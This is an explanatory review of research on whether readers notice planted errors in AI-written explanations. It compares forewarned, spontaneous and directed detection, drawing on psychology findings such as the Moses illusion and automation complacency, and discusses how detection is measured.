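# Forewarned and spontaneous detection of flaws in AI explanations

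## The same error under four sets of instructions

A person's detection of a mistake in an explanation written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is forewarned if somebody has told them beforehand that there may be mistakes. It is spontaneous if nobody has and they notice the mistake while doing something else. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now explain symptoms, tax rules and homework problems to many people, and their wrong explanations can read as smoothly as their right ones. To find out whether readers notice, researchers put a known mistake, called a *planted error*, into an explanation and count how many readers find it.

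The count can depend on what the researchers say to the reader first. The following explanation, an invented one, contains a single planted error:

> Water boils once its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air around it. Air pressure falls as you climb, so at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C rather than 100 °C. Because the water reaches the boil sooner, pasta needs fewer minutes in the pot than at sea level.

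The last sentence is wrong. Water does boil sooner at altitude, but it boils at a lower temperature, so the pasta takes longer to cook.

Suppose a researcher gives this text to four people. Ines is asked only to use the answer to plan dinner in a mountain hut. If she catches the mistake, that is *spontaneous detection*, noticing an error while pursuing another goal, with no warning and no request to look for errors. Tom gets the same task with one line added, "AI answers can contain mistakes." This is a *general forewarning*, a warning that errors may be present, without details of where, of what kind or how often. Ruth, also planning dinner, reads that the assistant tends to get the direction of an effect wrong and to write "fewer" where it should write "more". This is a *specific forewarning*, a warning that specifies where errors occur, in what kind of content, or how often ("one answer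 in three contains an error" would also count). Omar is asked to mark anything false in the text instead of planning dinner. This is a *directed search*, a task whose stated goal includes finding or reporting errors.

### Belief and goal

The instructions differ in what the reader believes about errors and in what the reader is trying to do, two things that are easy to confuse. Tom wants dinner, as Ines does, but has one more thing to bear in mind. Omar has a different job, which he could do perfectly without caring how long pasta takes.

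| | Researcher says nothing about errors | Researcher says errors may be present |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: use the explanation** | Spontaneous detection (Ines) | General forewarning (Tom), specific forewarning (Ruth) |
| **Goal: find or report errors** | Directed search (Omar) | Directed search plus a forewarning |

The request to mark mistakes gives Omar a belief as well as a goal, because he knows that people seldom ask for this in a text they think has none. Omar therefore differs from Ines in both belief and goal, whereas Tom differs from her almost only in belief. A belief can also lead to a goal. Ruth, who knows what sort of slip to expect, may well start looking for it. The table sorts people by what the researcher told them and asked of them, regardless of how they interpret it.

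Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) provide a real example of the remaining cell in *EduPanel*. They had twelve people with teaching experience score teaching videos, then showed them an AI system's scores and reasons for the same videos, with some of the scores deliberately altered. The instruction was "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", which gives a general forewarning and then a goal. Nobody told the raters that errors had been planted.

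Research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before, provides some evidence that the distinction is worth making. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies. It coded whether people were warned that statements might be false separately from the task they had on first reading, such as judging truth or just reading. The first-reading task was among the variables that accounted for differences between results.

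*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating the effect of people's beliefs from that of their goals. Participants read product claims, many of them labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study. For one group 60% of the claims were advertising, and for another 20%. When people simply read the claims, they later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones. When they had to judge the truth of each claim as they read it, this difference disappeared. The share of advertising made no difference in either experiment, so giving people more reason for doubt did not have the effect that changing their goal did. But that reason may have been weak. In the reading experiment, people did not rate repeated advertising claims significantly lower than other repeated claims, which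 suggests that the labels had never worried them much. Bell and colleagues also tested the two goals in separate experiments, whereas Brashier and colleagues, in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, varied the goal within one study. Some participants first rated how interesting statements were and others how truthful, and repetition had an effect only after the ratings of interest.

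A search goal also changes how people read. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked people's eyes as they read single pages under different instructions. People checking for spelling errors spent longer on the page and skipped fewer words than ordinary readers, but scored lower on comprehension. Checking spelling takes little attention to meaning, so someone looking for false claims may miss less of it. Still, it would be unwise to assume that Omar differs from Ines only in being more motivated.

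### Three hard cases

A participant who must rate the accuracy of every answer is doing a directed search by the definition above, even if the researchers have said nothing about errors. Rating accuracy means looking for inaccuracy, so the errors she finds don't count as spontaneous detections. After a few answers, she will probably also have guessed why the researchers want the ratings.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, take the other view of a similar case. They showed 800 people one moral judgment each, with an AI system's step-by-step reasoning for it, and asked, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They describe the answers as "spontaneous, low-friction scrutiny", arguing that a quick yes-or-no resembles ordinary use, where people skim. They have a point about effort, and since each person saw only one item, the question could not affect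 how anyone read the next one. But the researchers still raised the possibility of an error and asked for a verdict on it, and nobody does either for Ines.

The experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. Its 180 participants used a prepared AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the brief. One answer, for example, offered a lock with a two-week delivery time when the deadline was one week. The instructions never used the word "error", but they told participants to evaluate each response against the stated requirements while also considering their own preferences. Checking answers against requirements is meant to reveal broken ones, so this looks like a directed search, though a mild one because participants also had to consider their own tastes.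 Putting the experiment in the top row of the table would not be a serious mistake.

Next, a learner works through a lesson with an AI tutor on a screen that has a "report a problem" button, as in some tutoring studies. The button, which plenty of ordinary websites also have, gives her a way to report errors but doesn't make reporting them her goal. As long as her task is to learn the material, what she reports counts as spontaneous detection. It no longer does if the researchers ask her to use the button whenever something looks wrong, or pay her per report, because reporting errors is then part of her task. A label such as "AI can be wrong: report mistakes here" would give her both a way to report errors and the goal of reporting them.

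The last case is the user who already distrusts AI, which is common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A few brought up inaccuracy in an open question about their feelings, before the survey had mentioned mistakes. If Ines is one of these people, she still isn't forewarned in the sense used here, because a forewarning is something the researcher says. A careful experiment would measure her distrust and expect to find it in Tom's group as well. Her distrust does affect what a general forewarning can do. Most of Kelley and colleagues' respondents already believed that AI makes mistakes, so the sentence "AI answers can contain mistakes" could affect them only by reminding them at the right moment.

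### From a doubt to a decision

"Noticing" an error can mean several things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who use AI to get something done, and separates three things that those studies often conflate. *Skepticism* is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. *Verification* is checking it against one or more other sources, and a person can attempt this without finding the error. *Reliance* is whether the response affects the person's decision. It helps to count identifying the error separately, because some readers can do it without checking. For example, anyone who has cooked at 3,000 metres will know that the last sentence about the pasta is false.

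The four acts are suspecting, verifying, identifying and declining to rely, and each can occur without the next. Ines may find "fewer minutes" a little odd but put the pasta on without checking because she is hungry. She may check the packet, find a cooking time of ten minutes and nothing about altitude, and stop doubting, in which case she has verified without identifying the error. Or she may work out that the sentence is wrong and still take the pasta off early because the gas is running low.

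Real users do much the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chatbot whose answers the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. One pattern associated with heavy overreliance was hesitating over an answer, asking the chatbot a follow-up question, and then adopting the misinformation. After their own study, Zheng and colleagues explained each broken requirement to participants and asked whether they had noticed it at the time. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 92% of the cases where they reported noticing nothing, 90% of those where they had merely suspected something, and 24% of those where they reported noticing the specific problem. Suspicion alone therefore made almost no difference. The 24% figure is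 less certain because participants gave these reports after hearing the answer, and some who said they had noticed the problem may not have.

Conversation logs raise a related difficulty because they don't record whether a user opened a source or looked elsewhere. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted 368,644 user replies to chatbot claims and recommendations into accepting, checking and challenging, and found that 28.7% checked or challenged. Checking here means asking the assistant for its evidence or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", which shows doubt but doesn't verify the claim against another source. Biswas and Lin therefore treat scrutiny as a visible act and don't claim that it succeeded.

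A person can also decline to rely on a wrong answer without ever having doubted it, as Ines would if she decided on bread and cheese. The raters in the teaching-video experiment had scored every video before they saw the AI system's scores, so a rater who left her own score alone had resisted a planted error whether or not she noticed it. Raters revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. With rates so close together, an unrevised score is very little evidence of whether the rater spotted anything. Dong and colleagues also asked raters how far they agreed with each AI score, and those answers do show whether a rater spotted an error.

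### Hits, false alarms and discernment

Suppose now that many people read many explanations, some flawed and some sound, and flag those they think are flawed. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed explanations that they flag. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound explanations that they wrongly flag. *Discernment* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The figures below are invented:

| Readers (invented figures) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discernment |
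|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Warned | 45% | 28% | 17 points |
| Searching | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The hit rates alone overstate how much the warning helped in this example. Warned readers caught more than twice as many errors as unwarned readers, but mostly because they had become more suspicious. They flagged 25 more of every hundred flawed explanations and 24 more of every hundred sound ones, so they were barely better at telling the two apart. The searching readers caught 15 percentage points more of the errors than the warned readers, and their false alarm rate was only two points higher.

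The same subtraction applies to published figures. In the experiment on moral judgments, people flagged 39.4% of the reasoning from which Park and colleagues had removed a necessary step, but also 15.5% of the sound reasoning, which leaves a discernment of about 24 points. For contradictions, the hit rate was 69.0% and discernment was 53.5 points. The teaching-video raters caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, a difference of 34 points. These numbers don't show which set of instructions works better, because the errors, the material and the readers all differ between the studies. To learn what the instructions do, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only what they tell the reader.

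## Why readers miss errors when nobody has told them to look

Suppose Ines, who is only planning dinner, misses the mistake about the pasta. She may not have considered that the answer could be wrong. She may have compared the sentence with what she knows, but too loosely to notice the error. She may have stopped checking because the assistant's last twenty answers were fine. Or she may not know how altitude affects cooking. The line "AI answers can contain mistakes" would have a different effect in each case, and in the last it would help only if it prompted her to look the matter up.

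Psychologists have studied these possibilities separately, mostly before chatbots existed, using lies, trivia questions and control panels. Applying their results to AI explanations requires some extrapolation, more for some results than for others.

### Doubt that never arises

According to truth-default theory, people presume that what others tell them is honest, usually without considering that it might not be. Levine (2014), who set out the theory, regards this presumption as useful because most of what people say is honest, and checking every remark would leave little time for anything else. People start to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as a speaker with an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from somebody else. In *When to believe lies*, Levine uses his own readers as an example, suggesting that most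 of them will not have wondered whether he really wrote the book he says he wrote until he raises the question.

Decades of research on lie detection could not test the idea, because researchers asked every participant to judge whether somebody was lying, and that question is itself a trigger. Clare and Levine looked for judgments that nobody had asked for and found few (*Documenting the Truth-Default*, 2019). *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) gives figures from two experiments conducted in 2013. In one, participants watched taped interviews and wrote down their thoughts, which coders then searched for any mention of whether the speaker was telling the truth. Participants mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the interviews when they listed their thoughts before being asked about it, and for 23.93% when the question came first. In the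 other experiment, participants interviewed an actor face to face, and the figures were under 1% and 8.46%.

In his own experiment, Clare showed 186 students a ten-minute job interview and told some of them that the applicant might be deceptive and that they should try to tell if she was lying. In this report's terms, those students did a directed search with a forewarning. Among students who listed their thoughts before answering any questions, those without the instruction wrote an average of 0.42 thoughts about honesty and those with it wrote 0.79, out of roughly seven relevant thoughts each. Even students told to look for lies wrote mostly about other things. Clare also varied whether the job could affect the students' own lives. Students agreed that the job mattered more to them when it could, but he detected no increase in their thoughts about honesty.

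Unprompted doubt seems to be more common in some settings than in others. The average of 0.42 thoughts per interview is much higher than one would expect from 4% of messages, perhaps because a job applicant has an obvious reason to flatter herself and ten minutes to do it. Students may also have had thoughts they didn't write down. When Clare asked the uninstructed students directly, they tended to agree that they had considered the applicant's honesty, averaging 5.26 on a seven-point scale. The question may have given them the idea, or the thought lists may have missed something.

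Some psychologists also dispute that belief is a default. They think a listener with little information makes a sensible guess, which is usually to believe, since most statements are true. The two views make different predictions about warnings. If people are guessing from the odds, a warning that one answer in three is wrong should affect them more than a reminder that errors exist, because it changes the odds. However, in the product-claims experiments described earlier, Bell and colleagues found that a larger share of advertising made no difference, so people may not readily adjust their guesses.

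A larger gap here is that judging whether an adviser is honest differs from judging whether its advice is accurate. Ines can be quite sure that a chatbot isn't trying to deceive her and still wonder whether it is right about the pasta. Blanchard and colleagues note that people rarely judge honesty unprompted, and cite this as a reason to expect that people using AI to get something done will seldom question it, but they leave open whether the finding extends to AI advisers.

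On this account, a warning is one of Levine's triggers, so it should at least make the reader start evaluating the explanation. How well she evaluates it depends on what she can use to judge it. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, reports that forewarning people about deception made them better at recognising lies and worse at recognising honest statements, and that the gains and losses averaged out. Participants in such experiments judge largely by the speaker's manner, which is a poor guide. Levine argues that people do much better when they know something about the subject, or can check facts and judge whether a story is plausible. An explanation on a screen has no manner beyond its prose, so the reader has mainly the content to judge. A warning should therefore help a reader who knows the subject.

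### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, now known as the *Moses illusion*, in 1981. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates two decades of research on it. Erickson and Mattson's first experiment used only four such questions, and people gave the ordinary answer 52.3% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. The illusion occurs only when the wrong name is closely related to the right one, so it fails if Moses is replaced with Nixon.

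Erickson and Mattson had told their participants that some of the questions might have something wrong with them. The illusion in its classic form therefore occurs despite a general warning, and is not a failure of spontaneous detection. In experiments that ask people to report bad questions, it occurs even though they have been asked to search for errors. It belongs in this section because its explanation, if correct, applies at least as strongly to readers whom nobody has warned.

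A related case is closer to Ines's situation. In Barton and Sanford's 1993 experiments, which Büttner also tabulates, a questionnaire about social issues asked where to bury the survivors of a crash. In one wording, 26% of people noticed the problem when it was an air crash and 80% when it was a bicycle crash. Presumably they all knew that survivors are alive, but an air crash makes people think of death and burial so much more readily than a bicycle crash that they overlook the word "survivors". Whether unsuspecting readers usually miss an error or usually catch it can therefore depend on how well it fits its context.

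Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) offer a possible explanation in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. To answer a question, a person has to find the relevant memory, and because the question seldom has exactly the wording in which she stored it, she relies on a good enough match. The terms of the question activate associated ideas, and if enough of the activation converges on the story of the ark, she accepts the story and answers from it. Moses adds to the match because, like Noah, he is an old man with a beard in the Bible who had dealings with a great deal of water. Nixon has no such connections, so his name does not add to the match. Requiring exact matches would make memory work less well in ordinary life, since questions, faces and voices vary from one occasion to the next.

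Other explanations seem more obvious, and Kamas and colleagues review the experiments with which Reder and Kusbit had excluded them in 1991:

- People may notice the wrong name and politely answer the question that the researcher must have meant. If so, ignoring a wrong name should be harder than reporting it, since it takes an extra step. Participants in fact found it easier and faster to answer the gist of a question than to report that something was wrong with it.
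- People may skip over the name without reading it properly. But when the researchers displayed the questions word by word, participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong name when they missed it than when they caught it.
- People may know about Noah but fail to bring the fact to mind. To test this, the researchers had participants study the true facts shortly beforehand. That made them quicker and more accurate in answering, but it did not reliably improve detection. In Büttner's table the illusion rate is 31% with study and 35% without.

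The last of these also bears on whether readers had the knowledge. So do the tests that Kamas and colleagues gave after most of their experiments, which asked, for example, who took the animals onto the ark. Participants answered roughly 76% to 80% of these correctly, and the illusion persisted when the researchers analysed only the questions on facts that each person had shown they knew. Similarly, Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, describe readers who pass over a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. Expertise in a subject weakens the illusion, so better knowledge does help, but readers can know a fact and still miss the error.

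An experiment by Kamas and colleagues bears on whether people can tighten their matching at will, if it is too loose. Half the participants only had to press a button to say whether each question was distorted, while the rest also had to answer the questions. The button-only group caught 62% of the planted errors, against 40% for the others, but wrongly rejected 11% of the sound questions, against 5%. Their discernment was therefore higher, at 51 points against 35. Kamas and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this group was no better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. On their measure of sensitivity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the button-only group scored 0.83 and the others 0.79, a difference that chance could explain.

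The two measures give different results because they treat caution differently. Someone who almost never says "distorted" can become slightly less cautious and gain many more hits than false alarms without becoming more perceptive. Simple subtraction counts that as improvement, whereas the sensitivity measure tries to discount it. The tasks are also harder to compare because people who had to answer the questions could say "don't know", and did so for about a fifth of the distorted ones, while the button-pressers had to choose. The searchers did catch more, so I would not take the experiment as proof that searching is useless. It is better evidence that the looseness of the match is hard to overcome by effort alone.

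Reminding people of the relevant knowledge did help. In another experiment, Kamas and colleagues put an innocent-looking question just before the distorted one. When it was about something only Moses did, such as "What sea did Moses part?", people fell for the illusion 30% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% when it was unrelated or about something Moses and Noah share. The questions specific to Moses made participants more sensitive to distortions without making them more inclined to call questions distorted in general. Printing the critical name in capital letters made them slightly more sensitive but also more inclined to reject sound questions, and they still missed about one error in four.

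Attempts to motivate readers have had mixed results. Büttner lists a Dutch experiment from 1997 in which the illusion rate was 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight. But paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones has reduced the illusion only slightly, which recalls Clare's finding that higher stakes had little effect on thoughts about honesty. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) found that a hard-to-read font made people more likely to notice the wrong name, but also less likely to answer sound questions correctly. AI explanations, with their smooth prose, are at the other extreme of readability.

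If the partial-matching account is right, a general warning should help only modestly, even among readers who have the knowledge to spot the error, because a wary reader still relies on the same loose match. A warning that reminds readers of the relevant distinction should help more. For example, asking Ines beforehand whether food cooks faster in hotter water might make "fewer minutes" clash with what she knows, whereas just telling her to be careful would not.

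### Checking that nobody asked for

Research on *validation*, the comparison of incoming statements with what one already knows, suggests that unprompted readers are less passive than both accounts so far imply. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, argue that readers make this comparison routinely, quickly and unintentionally as part of understanding a sentence.

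Asking readers whether they had checked would spoil the test, so the researchers used a task in which truth was irrelevant. In an invented example, the words "snow", "is" and "hot" appear one after another on a screen, and the reader has to say as fast as she can whether the last word is spelled correctly. The correct response is "yes", but if she has already noticed that the sentence is false, she is prepared to say "no", and this interference slows her response. People show a similar delay when they name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. The task also needs misspelled words, for which the correct response is "no", to distinguish interference from a general slowdown. A general slowdown would affect both responses, whereas interference should mainly affect "yes" responses.

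Richter and colleagues found that pattern when people had firm knowledge about the statements, but not when their knowledge was weak. Isberner and Richter (2013), in *Can Readers Ignore Implausibility?*, then found it for words that were implausible in a short context but not strictly false. It appeared both when participants judged a word's spelling and when they judged its colour, which does not require reading. The authors' analyses suggested that the delay did not occur simply because the implausible words were harder to predict.

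Researchers disagree about how routine this checking is. Using a different task, Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the Truth of Propositions*, found signs of validation when participants judged sentences true or false on other trials, but not when they compared sentences on those trials. Some of the checking may therefore depend on a goal supplied by the experiment, which would be more consistent with the findings on goals in the previous section.

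Involuntary checking contradicts the strong version of truth-default theory, on which an unprompted reader accepts everything at face value. But truth-default theory itself needs some such checking. Levine's list of triggers includes a clash with known facts, which can only trigger doubt if some process in the reader has compared the statement with those facts before she became suspicious. The two lines of research also measure very different things. A delayed keypress does not mean that the reader could say what was wrong, or would mention it when listing her thoughts. She may only feel that a sentence is slightly off and carry on reading.

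The Moses illusion is harder to reconcile with routine validation. Weak or inaccessible knowledge does not explain it, because participants in the Moses experiments had often just shown, or were about to show, that they knew the fact, and studying it beforehand barely helped. The errors readers catch and the errors they miss more plausibly differ in how closely they resemble the truth. Validation that relied on partial matching would immediately reject hot snow, which resembles nothing in memory, but accept Moses on the ark because it closely resembles Noah on the ark.

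Routine validation therefore limits the other accounts without refuting them. It covers errors that plainly contradict what readers firmly know. A warning should add little for those errors, because readers already notice them as they read. At most, it might persuade readers to take what they notice seriously. Most readers would spot an error as blatant as hot snow in an AI explanation. The mistakes worth worrying about are of the Moses kind, where one term, number or direction is wrong and the rest of the passage supports it. For example, "fewer minutes" follows two true sentences and sounds like their natural conclusion.

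### The reliable assistant

The experiments above test readers on a single question or sentence. People who use an AI system for months may have seen it give mostly correct answers. Engineers and psychologists encountered the same problem in cockpits and control rooms, where automatic systems took over tasks and human operators stayed on to monitor them. They use the term *automation complacency* for poor monitoring of a system that has mostly worked.

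Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and attribute complacency to the way operators divide limited attention among several tasks. Each correct result from an automatic system makes it more reasonable to attend to something else. So complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied from one period to the next. The difference disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task.

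Unlike in the other accounts, the complacent operator may never have looked at the instrument that would have shown the problem. She need not have believed a false reading or matched it too loosely against her knowledge. A chatbot user does something similar by leaving a source unopened or a paragraph half-read. Blanchard and colleagues mention a suggestion from recent research that people who regularly use generative AI may hand over the job of overseeing their own thinking, a state described as "cognitive surrender".

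It is less clear whether a warning can counteract complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that instructions and training do not prevent automation bias, their term for mistakes people make by relying on a faulty decision aid. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told one group that the aid could fail, and let the other group see it fail during training. They then recorded how much of the information needed to confirm each diagnosis the participants called up. People who had seen the aid fail checked more than people who had only been told it could, although checking remained incomplete. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

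The study was small, and it had no group that was told nothing, so it cannot show what effect the verbal warning had. Its comparison of a warning with first-hand experience of a failure is still useful, because ordinary chatbot users get the warning on every visit but may go a long time without recognising a failure. When users miss errors, the assistant continues to look reliable to them.

The operators in these experiments also differ from Ines because monitoring was part of their job. They knew that the system might fail and that they were responsible for catching the failure. If even they became complacent, somebody who is only trying to cook dinner should become complacent more easily. On this account, a warning should help when it directs the reader's attention to what needs checking. It should help less as correct answers accumulate, and least when the reader is busiest.

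### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

All four accounts concern readers who could have caught the error. A reader has *unused knowledge* when she knows the fact that would expose an error but does not bring it to bear, and *missing knowledge* when she does not know the fact at all. The accounts give different reasons for the disuse and so differ about how much a general forewarning will achieve:

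| Account | Why the knowledge goes unused | What a general forewarning should do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | The possibility of a falsehood never comes to mind | Prompt evaluation, with a clear gain for readers who know the subject |
| Partial matching | The error resembles the truth closely enough to pass | Help a little, since the match stays loose |
| Routine validation | It usually does get used if it is firm and the clash is plain | Add little for obvious errors |
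| Automation complacency | Attention has gone to other tasks | Help while it redirects attention, then fade |

The four accounts agree that a warning doesn't help readers detect a flaw when they lack the relevant knowledge. A warned reader who knows nothing about altitude and cooking can become more suspicious of the whole explanation, but she can't tell which sentence is flawed. If she flags more flawed explanations, she will also flag more sound ones, and her discernment will stay near zero. A reader with a false belief is worse off. If she is convinced that pasta cooks faster whenever water boils sooner, she will check the flawed sentence, find that it matches her belief, and feel reassured.

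A reader who lacks the relevant knowledge can still find an error in two ways. If the explanation contradicts itself, as in the texts used to study whether children notice contradictions, she only needs to hold both statements in mind. Otherwise, she can look the matter up. A warning may therefore help a reader who could never have found the error by thinking, if it prompts her to check a source such as a cookbook. Researchers cannot detect this benefit if they forbid outside sources, and if they allow them, they need to record who used one.

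To test the prediction, researchers would find out which facts each reader knows, warn half the readers, and compare the warning's effect on errors they could have caught with its effect on errors they could not. The timing of the knowledge test matters because reading an error can apparently interfere with knowledge people already have. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had read a distorted question later gave the wrong term as the answer to a direct question 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people who had read the sound version. An error in an explanation might well interfere more than one in a trivia question, because explanations are written to teach. Readers tested only afterwards would then seem to lack some facts they had known but not used. Testing beforehand avoids that problem but draws attention to the facts. Researchers could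 also test a comparable group who never see the explanation, though that shows only how common the knowledge is, not which readers had it.

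## Measuring whether people notice AI errors unprompted

A researcher who wants to know whether Ines noticed the mistake about the pasta cannot simply ask her, because asking "Did anything in the answer seem wrong?" alerts her that something may have been. If she is asked while the answer is still in front of her, she will probably reread it, and the researcher will have measured a directed search. If she is asked after dinner, the question can no longer affect what she did, but it can easily turn a vague feeling that the sentence was odd into a memory of having seen the mistake. The effect can be large. Clare's listeners mentioned honesty almost six times as often when the question about it came first.

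Researchers therefore either watch what people do with an answer and infer what they noticed, or let them finish and then ask.

### Four figures from one experiment

Zheng and colleagues used both approaches on the same 180 people, so their results show how far the measures disagree. They were studying clarifying questions, which an assistant may ask about a user's preferences before it answers. Half the participants answered two of these before each piece of advice, and the other half got the advice straight away. Each piece was about 200 words long, and the brief listing the requirements stayed on the screen beside the chat. The advice could conflict with a requirement, for instance by recommending earbuds with sealed tips and noise cancelling to a cyclist who needed to hear traffic.

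The researchers never mentioned errors, but they did ask participants to evaluate each answer against the requirements. They also promised a £0.20 bonus for careful answers, which they paid to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. People without such instructions would presumably catch fewer of these errors, so the results probably overestimate spontaneous detection.

After reading an answer, participants marked any paragraph they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant about it, or chose to use the answer as it was. The researchers waited until participants had finished all three scenarios and a questionnaire about the assistant before explaining each planted error and asking whether they had noticed it. They told participants that their reply to this question would not affect payment.

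| Share of flawed answers for which participants… | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| named the planted error in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| marked the flawed paragraph for a change | 43% | 34% |
| later said they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% |
| later said they had noticed it or suspected a problem | 73% | 63% |

Among people who got their advice straight away, the detection rate ranges from 38% to 73%, depending on the row. The two groups differ by eight to ten percentage points in every row, always in the same direction, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

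A clearer difference appeared among participants who had answered clarifying questions. They named the error in 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked them about, and in 37% when it concerned the one topic it had not. The paragraph on a topic it had asked about always respected the participant's stated preference. For example, someone who preferred to fit a smart lock herself got a paragraph about doing so, and was then less likely to object that a part would arrive after her deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such topics felt settled or that the personalised text looked well considered, but their design cannot separate these explanations. Either way, an assistant's manner can lower detection even when nobody has mentioned errors.

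The rates also depend heavily on the kind of error. In a pilot study, 21 people each received one sound answer, one that broke a requirement, and one that met every requirement but contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error. Participants could find the broken requirement just by comparing the paragraph with the brief next to it, but they had to open a source to find the factual error. So few people caught the factual errors that the main experiment could hardly have shown a difference between conditions, so the researchers used only broken requirements. The table therefore describes errors chosen partly because people could catch them. A pilot with 21 people gives a very rough estimate, but the 38% should not be applied to invented facts, which are a common kind of chatbot error.

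### Comments, requests and edits

The best evidence that someone noticed an error is an unprompted remark that says what the error is, since that is hard to do by luck. Zheng and colleagues had two people independently code all 254 written requests, and the coders agreed almost perfectly on which ones identified the planted error. Participants complained of a nonexistent violation in only about 1% of trials. So participants who were counted as detecting the error almost certainly did notice it.

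This measure misses people who notice an error but don't mention it. If a participant chose to use an answer unchanged, she wrote no request, and the researchers counted her as not having reported the error, even if she had noticed it. At home, people have even less reason to write anything. Ines, for example, can correct the cooking time in her head without telling the assistant.

Counting every follow-up message instead would include many that aren't about errors. Participants who got their advice straight away wrote a request in 54% of trials. In 19% of trials they asked for something more to their taste, and in 16% they wanted more information, an explanation or further options. In another 3% they asked the assistant to check a requirement without claiming that the answer had broken it, which might reflect real doubt or just ordinary care.

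The wording of a question can help to distinguish objections from requests for information. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a chatbot gave deliberately bad advice about surviving on the moon and in the desert. Participants' follow-up questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", which is plainly an objection, and "Why are salt tablets useful?", which could come from a sceptic or from somebody who wanted to learn about salt tablets.

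Edits, like requests for changes, are an imperfect measure of whether people notice errors, because people revise text for many reasons. Participants who weren't asked clarifying questions marked 43% of the flawed paragraphs for a change, but also 19% of the sound ones. For participants who answered clarifying questions, the figures were 34% and 12%. Subtracting the rate for sound paragraphs from the rate for flawed ones, as with false alarms and hits, leaves 24 points for the first group and 22 for the second. By this measure, answering clarifying questions made people less inclined to ask for changes of any kind but hardly affected their ability to tell flawed paragraphs from sound ones. The subtraction is only approximate, because people may ask to change a sound paragraph out of preference, such as wanting a different restaurant, rather than because they think it contains an error.

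People can also edit a text and leave the error in it. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by simulating how physicians answer patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites worked through 18 messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers examined whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent". According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians did not sufficiently address the errors. Three quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

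Those ranges appear to describe each of the four flawed drafts separately. If so, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and 13 to 15 failed to correct its error. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have edited it but still sent the error, and a study that counted any edit as a detection would have included them.

Whether the physicians caught errors spontaneously depends on their instructions. If the researchers asked them only to reply to the patients, those who fixed an error noticed it while pursuing another goal. If the researchers asked them to check the drafts, they were deliberately looking for errors, and the low rate of correction would be even more worrying. The counts fit either case, so they are better evidence about how well edits measure detection than about how often physicians notice errors unprompted.

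### Clicks and reading times

Logs of what people click and how long they read can be collected without interrupting anyone, but they are weak evidence that a particular person noticed a particular error.

Zheng and colleagues attached a source to every paragraph. Participants opened at least one source for 46% of answers without clarifying questions and for 37% with them, a difference that chance could explain. But the flawed paragraphs reported their sources accurately. The earbuds did have noise cancelling, which was what made them unsuitable. Whether a participant clicked to verify the answer or out of curiosity about the price, the source alone would not have shown that the recommendation broke the brief. Opening the source would be much more informative in an experiment with planted factual errors, though the reader would still have to find the relevant line.

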